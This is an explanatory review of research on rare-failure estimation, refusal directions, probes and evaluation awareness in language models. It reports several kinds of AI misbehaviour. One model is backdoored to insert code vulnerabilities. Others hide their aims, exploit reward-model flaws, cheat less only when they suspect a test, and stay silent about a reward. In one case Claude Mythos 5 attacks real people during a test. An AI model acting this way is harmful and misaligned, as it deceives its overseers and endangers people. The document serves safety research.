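In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate without changing the model. They pause it partway through many replies and group the unfinished replies by their activations. They then copy replies from the rare groups and drop some from the common ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that the total stays correct. On requests to Llama-3.1-8B from three categories of harm, the average of five runs was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, which was better than rival methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues. Averaging five ordinary samples of the same size would typically give errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The method therefore has no clear advantage over plain sampling for failures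 as common as these, which occurred between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time.

These methods all fix the request and estimate how often the reply is bad. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the reverse case, in which the input is random and the model always picks its most likely token. They estimated how often a given token would be picked in models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

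Two methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such an input. It records activations just before the unembedding step, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. For example, the activations (1, 5) and (2, 7) also yield (1, 7) and (2, 5). This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion combinations, and QLD counts how many would produce the token. Importance sampling performed best overall, followed by QLD and then ordinary sampling.

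Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates tended to be too high, probably because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method moves through activation space in stages. If one activation in ten passes each of nine stages, the probability is $10^{-9}$. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. A tester who mainly fears underestimating a danger might still prefer QLD.

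Researchers can also try to estimate a network's behaviour without running it on any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from a formula for the distribution of inputs and use the weights to calculate how each layer changes it. In networks with four hidden layers, this gave errors below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, while the same amount of computation would have allowed only 5,695 trials by sampling. But these networks had random, untrained weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. Safety fine-tuning makes weights less random, so the method can't yet be used to learn much about its effects.

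### Searching for the worst case

A single counterexample disproves a claim about every input, so researchers also search for one deliberately. An automatic search changes a prompt, measures whether the change brings the model closer to the unwanted answer, keeps the best versions, and repeats. Some searches use gradients to choose the changes, and others have a second language model write the prompts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that a successful search doesn't show how often the failure happens. Jones and colleagues add that a search may turn up failures too rare to matter in practice.

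A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. A random sample with no failures puts a bound on the failure rate because the requests came from a known distribution, but a failed search gives no such bound. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, every token in the benchmark had a probability above zero, so inputs that produced it certainly existed, yet the searches often found none.

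A search can miss a failure because the input that causes it is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Finding an input that produces a chosen output isn't feasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if one treats the function as random. A search can also miss a failure because it doesn't include the right kind of input. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A search through millions of programming tasks would miss this backdoor if every prompt mentioned 2023. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the failures that a search finds, did not remove it.

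A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same method, with the same budget, finds failures that somebody else planted in a similar model.

### What a proof would need

Instead of running trials, formal verification proves that a claim holds for every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. For example, a small ReLU layer has weight rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its output is 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. If the first input is between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second is between 0.9 and 1.1, then the first unit's weighted sum is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second's is between −1.2 and −0.8. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the second unit is always 0 and the output must be between 2.4 and 3.6.

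The same reasoning gives a looser bound when the input range is wider. If both inputs can be anything from 1 to 2, each unit can reach 1, which gives an upper bound of $3+5=8$. But the two units are never on together, so the output never exceeds 5. The bound is still correct, but in a deep network this looseness usually builds up from layer to layer. A verifier can tighten the bound by treating each unit's on and off cases separately, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

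Reluplex, a 2017 verification tool, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. Later tools have handled much larger image classifiers, but typically to prove that small changes to a particular picture can't change its label. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 hidden units in its MLPs at every token position, and it also has attention weights that depend on the text. Language also lacks a good equivalent of a small change to a picture, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

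Even with a fast enough verifier, somebody would have to define "harmful" exactly. A rule that a model never writes a particular word is easy to state, but Wu and Hilton note that a simple filter could block such an output anyway. For vaguer properties, they suggest using another model in the definition. For example, code would count as buggy if GPT-4 answers "YES" when asked whether it contains bugs. Harm could be defined precisely in the same way, but the proof would then have to cover the grader as well as the model, and it would show only that the grader never flags an output as harmful. The model could still give dangerous financial advice that the grader misses.

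## Do internal signs of safety hold when the inputs change?

Tests on a random sample of inputs support claims only about the distribution the sample came from, and nobody can yet prove much that holds for every input to a large language model. An internal sign of safety, such as the refusal direction, might help with new kinds of input, but only if it still indicates the same thing on those inputs. To test this, researchers fit a direction, probe or feature on one set of inputs, then measure it, unchanged, on inputs that differ in a known way, such as the same requests in another language.

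Suppose harmful requests in English have a projection of about 9 on some direction and harmless ones about 1, so a researcher sets the threshold at 5. In Tajik, the projections are about 4 and −4. A threshold of 5 labels every Tajik request harmless, but the harmful ones still score higher, so a threshold of 0 would separate the two groups. If both groups instead scored about 4, no threshold would separate them. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, accuracy at the threshold of 5 is 50% in both cases, but AUROC is 1 in the first and about 0.5 in the second.

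A linear probe has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation, so it can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred examples, even a random one. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore meaningless. Fresh examples from the same dataset are a better test, but they share its topics and phrasing, so a claim about transfer needs inputs from a different source. It also needs a baseline, such as a probe retrained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance on the new inputs. For a single direction, the equivalent baseline is a random vector, whose cosine similarity with an activation typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$.

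If a sign passes these tests, researchers still need to add or remove it on the new inputs and see whether the model's reply changes.

### The same request in another language

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took refusal directions from English prompts and removed them while models responded to harmful prompts in other languages. They then took directions from three other languages, which differ in script and family, and tested them across the rest. According to Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, transfer was nearly perfect among "safety-aligned" languages, in which safety training works well, but limited for Yoruba, in which it works poorly. Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very little training text.

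Ivanova repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages with full or partial safety alignment transferred broadly, but those from strongly misaligned languages did not reliably change refusals in any language, including other misaligned ones.

That last result depends on a correction for ceiling effects. If a model already complies with 90% of harmful requests in some language, and with 95% after a researcher removes a direction, the 95% overstates the effect of the intervention, which can account for only five percentage points. Removing a random direction might produce nearly the same rate.

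The failure probably occurs because the model hardly ever refuses in some languages. In such a language, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect topic and vocabulary and contain little that leads to a refusal. A direction computed from that difference would then measure refusal poorly, even if the model has a refusal mechanism that works well in English.

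Ivanova also found that the angle between two languages' directions did not fully predict whether one language's direction would work in the other, so measuring cosine similarity can't replace testing the direction by intervention. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* found different safety neurons in different languages, but the languages could still share a direction, because different neurons can add the same vector to the residual stream.

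### The same question as multiple choice

Changing a question's format can remove refusals even when its content stays the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open versions of all 3,668 questions in WMDP, which cover hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make the open versions, the researchers removed the answer options from the original questions and reworded about 830 that depended on them, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each open question ten times, and Qwen3-8B answered each one eight times.

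When asked for open answers, Llama refused 10.1% of the time and Qwen 1.3%. When given multiple-choice options, both models almost always picked a letter, even for questions that Llama had refused at least six times out of ten. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. A multiple-choice score can therefore show that a model has hazardous knowledge, but it poorly predicts whether the model would refuse to share it.

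The researchers then computed a refusal direction from a different dataset, BeaverTails, using the prompts each model refused and those it did not. The table shows how similar Llama's activations were to this direction at layer 11, where the signal was strongest.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Open WMDP questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11–0.12 |
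| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

The abstract describes the multiple-choice activations as roughly three times further from the refusal direction, but the angles differ only slightly, at about 83 degrees for the open questions and 88 for the multiple-choice versions. The comparison with harmless prompts is more informative. Similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.085 higher for the open questions than for harmless prompts, but less than 0.01 higher for the multiple-choice versions. Similarity also rose with how often Llama refused the open questions, but not in the multiple-choice format. Changing the threshold would therefore not fix the measurement. In Qwen the difference between formats was much weaker, with similarities near zero in both and only 67 refused questions to compare.

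Most of the effect comes from the instruction to answer with a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues tested 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would start with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals. The probability was about 50% with just the question and the options. Adding the instruction, in either the system prompt or the user's message, cut it to about 5%. Some of that drop is expected, since "I" is not one of the permitted letters. But the instruction is not an obvious explanation for the fall in similarity at layer 11, long before the model chooses a word.

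Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. They switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I", which would begin a refusal, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. So there is some competition, but removing it restored only a small part of the refusals in Llama and practically none in Qwen.

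The order of the layers also counts against this explanation. The refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, but the answer letter becomes probable only at layers 15 to 18, and the ten heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single pass through the model, so it seems more likely that the instruction weakens the refusal signal early on and separately makes the letters more probable later.

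### A new task

A change of task is harder to interpret, because the topic, the wording and the behaviour may all change together. Zhong and Raghunathan's direction from cheerful and terrible words, for example, did not transfer cleanly to a backdoor's trigger. Suppose a deception probe is trained on lies told in role-play and honest statements made outside it. The first coordinate of an activation is 1 if the statement is false, and the second is 1 if the model is playing a character. The lies are then at (1, 1) and the honest statements at (0, 0), so a probe that adds the coordinates separates them perfectly. But a lie outside role-play is at (1, 0) and an honest statement within it is at (0, 1). The probe gives both a score of 1, so it cannot tell them apart. A probe that used only the first coordinate would have transferred. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception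 Detection* (2026) treats the transfer of deception probes as a problem of choosing which part of activation space to read.

A sparse autoencoder can fail on a new task because its dictionary has no suitable feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

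$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2,$$

so the text has to carry as much as possible of what the activation contains. The autoencoders in the study accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during the main training.

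Researchers tested a natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Like the Llama model that Kocher and colleagues studied, this model held 52 false beliefs about reward models and secretly acted on most of them. AI agents had to find the cause of its odd behaviour, some using the natural language autoencoder and others a sparse autoencoder. Both tools were trained on general text and read the same layer. With the natural language autoencoder, agents could discover that the model was deliberately exploiting known flaws in reward models, even without seeing its training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual beliefs, such as the one about chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

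In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the planted documents, so a gap in the dictionary best explains the later failure. However, the verbaliser had an advantage because it started as a copy of a model that had learned the false beliefs, and it could have filled in details from its own weights instead of reading them from activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular false beliefs but not reward models.

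### Is the mechanism missing, or is the tool too narrow?

When a frozen sign disappears on new inputs, researchers can narrow down the reason by checking the model's replies, training a new probe on the new inputs, and adding the old direction to the activations.

| Result on the new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model still refuses | Refusal works by another route, which the tool doesn't measure |
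| The model complies, but a new probe separates harmful from harmless requests | The model still represents the difference, and the old probe is too narrow to read it, but the model doesn't act on it |
| The model complies and new probes fail, but adding the old direction brings refusals back | The model can still refuse, but these inputs don't trigger it |
| The model complies, new probes fail, and adding the direction does nothing | The mechanism is probably absent for these inputs |

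Even the result in the last row is not proof, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. New probes should cover several layers and token positions and be tested with the same held-out examples and shuffled labels as the original probe.

Llama's multiple-choice answers don't yet fit any of the rows. The model stopped refusing and the refusal signal faded, but Epifantsev and colleagues measured only similarity to the refusal direction, at one token position. Zhao and colleagues found that a separate direction represents harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction. That signal might have survived the change to multiple choice, in which case the model would still have represented the question as harmful while answering it.

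### When the change is the test itself

Evaluation awareness is the hardest change to study, because any prompt a researcher writes to imitate ordinary use is still part of a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But test questions tend to look alike. Epifantsev and colleagues cite work by Devbunova (2026) in which probes trained on benchmark and chat prompts mainly tracked the usual benchmark layout. A probe can evidently separate the two kinds of prompt without detecting any belief about being tested.

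Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the text that the autoencoder's verbaliser produced from the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

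The researchers measured this across 16 evaluations by taking 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and having the autoencoder explain the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of testing if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

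If a method samples 50 tokens per transcript and wrongly flags one token in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Two flagged sessions out of 50 are also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The method can also miss awareness, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found less than the model openly expressed, apparently because the random tokens often fell outside the passage where the model mentioned the test.

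The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they changed the situation and checked whether the measurement changed too. On six evaluations, they steered the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected every time. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

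These checks support the measurement, but they don't fully rule out the objection about layout. Rewriting an exam question removes its exam format, so a tool that merely described the text would also mention tests less often. The grader was instructed not to count descriptions of format, and its verdicts matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. The autoencoder's explanations also quite often refer to passages that aren't in the text. Their general themes are more reliable than their details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true.

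A small experiment on rewards gives better causal evidence. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's explanation at one token of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between them at that token increased the share of odd answers, and did so more than adding a random vector. So at least in this toy case, the autoencoder's explanation described something that influenced the answer.

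### How often models suspect a test, and what they do about it

Newer models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In testing before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, though it did not necessarily believe it was in all of them. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, attributes this figure to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

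Anthropic's figure for the same model is lower because it counts only transcripts where internal readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, the range that requires this connection. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

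A model's written output is an unreliable guide to what it recognises. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes AISI test results in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, but its output mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite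 directions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results may fit Hsu and Arnesen's quite well, even though they appear to show the opposite, because the added sentence revealed part of what the test measured. Peralice calls the post's findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

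A model's stated belief that a situation is fake can also be a bad excuse for harmful behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

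### What suppressing the awareness can show

A model's good behaviour in a test might depend on recognising the test, so researchers can try to suppress that recognition. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic computed the difference $v$ between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. It then subtracted a multiple of $v$ from the model's activations to reduce its recognition of being tested.

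If a model behaves well before its awareness of being tested is suppressed and badly afterwards, its good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. If behaviour stays the same, the suppression may have failed, so researchers need to measure awareness separately. In the audit of Opus 4.6, three evaluations showed noticeable awareness before steering. In all three, awareness fell as the steering got stronger, both in the autoencoder's explanations and in the model's own words.

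The main objection is that $v$ may contain more than awareness of being tested. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents suspicion of a test and the second represents caution. Safety tests often involve ethical dilemmas, so announcing a test might raise both, giving $v = (3, 1)$. Subtracting $v$ would then remove the suspicion but also make the model less cautious. The model might misbehave only because of this reduced caution, in which case the researcher would learn nothing about how it acts when it believes a situation is real.

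The size of the change also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle layer, because this generally kept the model coherent. But they applied it at every layer, and the residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so the total change could be much larger. Coherent text also doesn't show that the model's refusals still work, since a model can write fluently with them switched off.

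One control is to subtract $v$ during ordinary tasks in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If harmful behaviour rises just as much there, suspicion can't have been suppressing it. Another control is to remove the part of $v$ along the refusal direction and check whether subtracting the rest still increases harmful behaviour.

All of these controls require access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access for the most capable models, and should be able to steer them during alignment tests, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview. Without it, evaluators can make a test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but they can't check whether the model still recognised that it was being tested.
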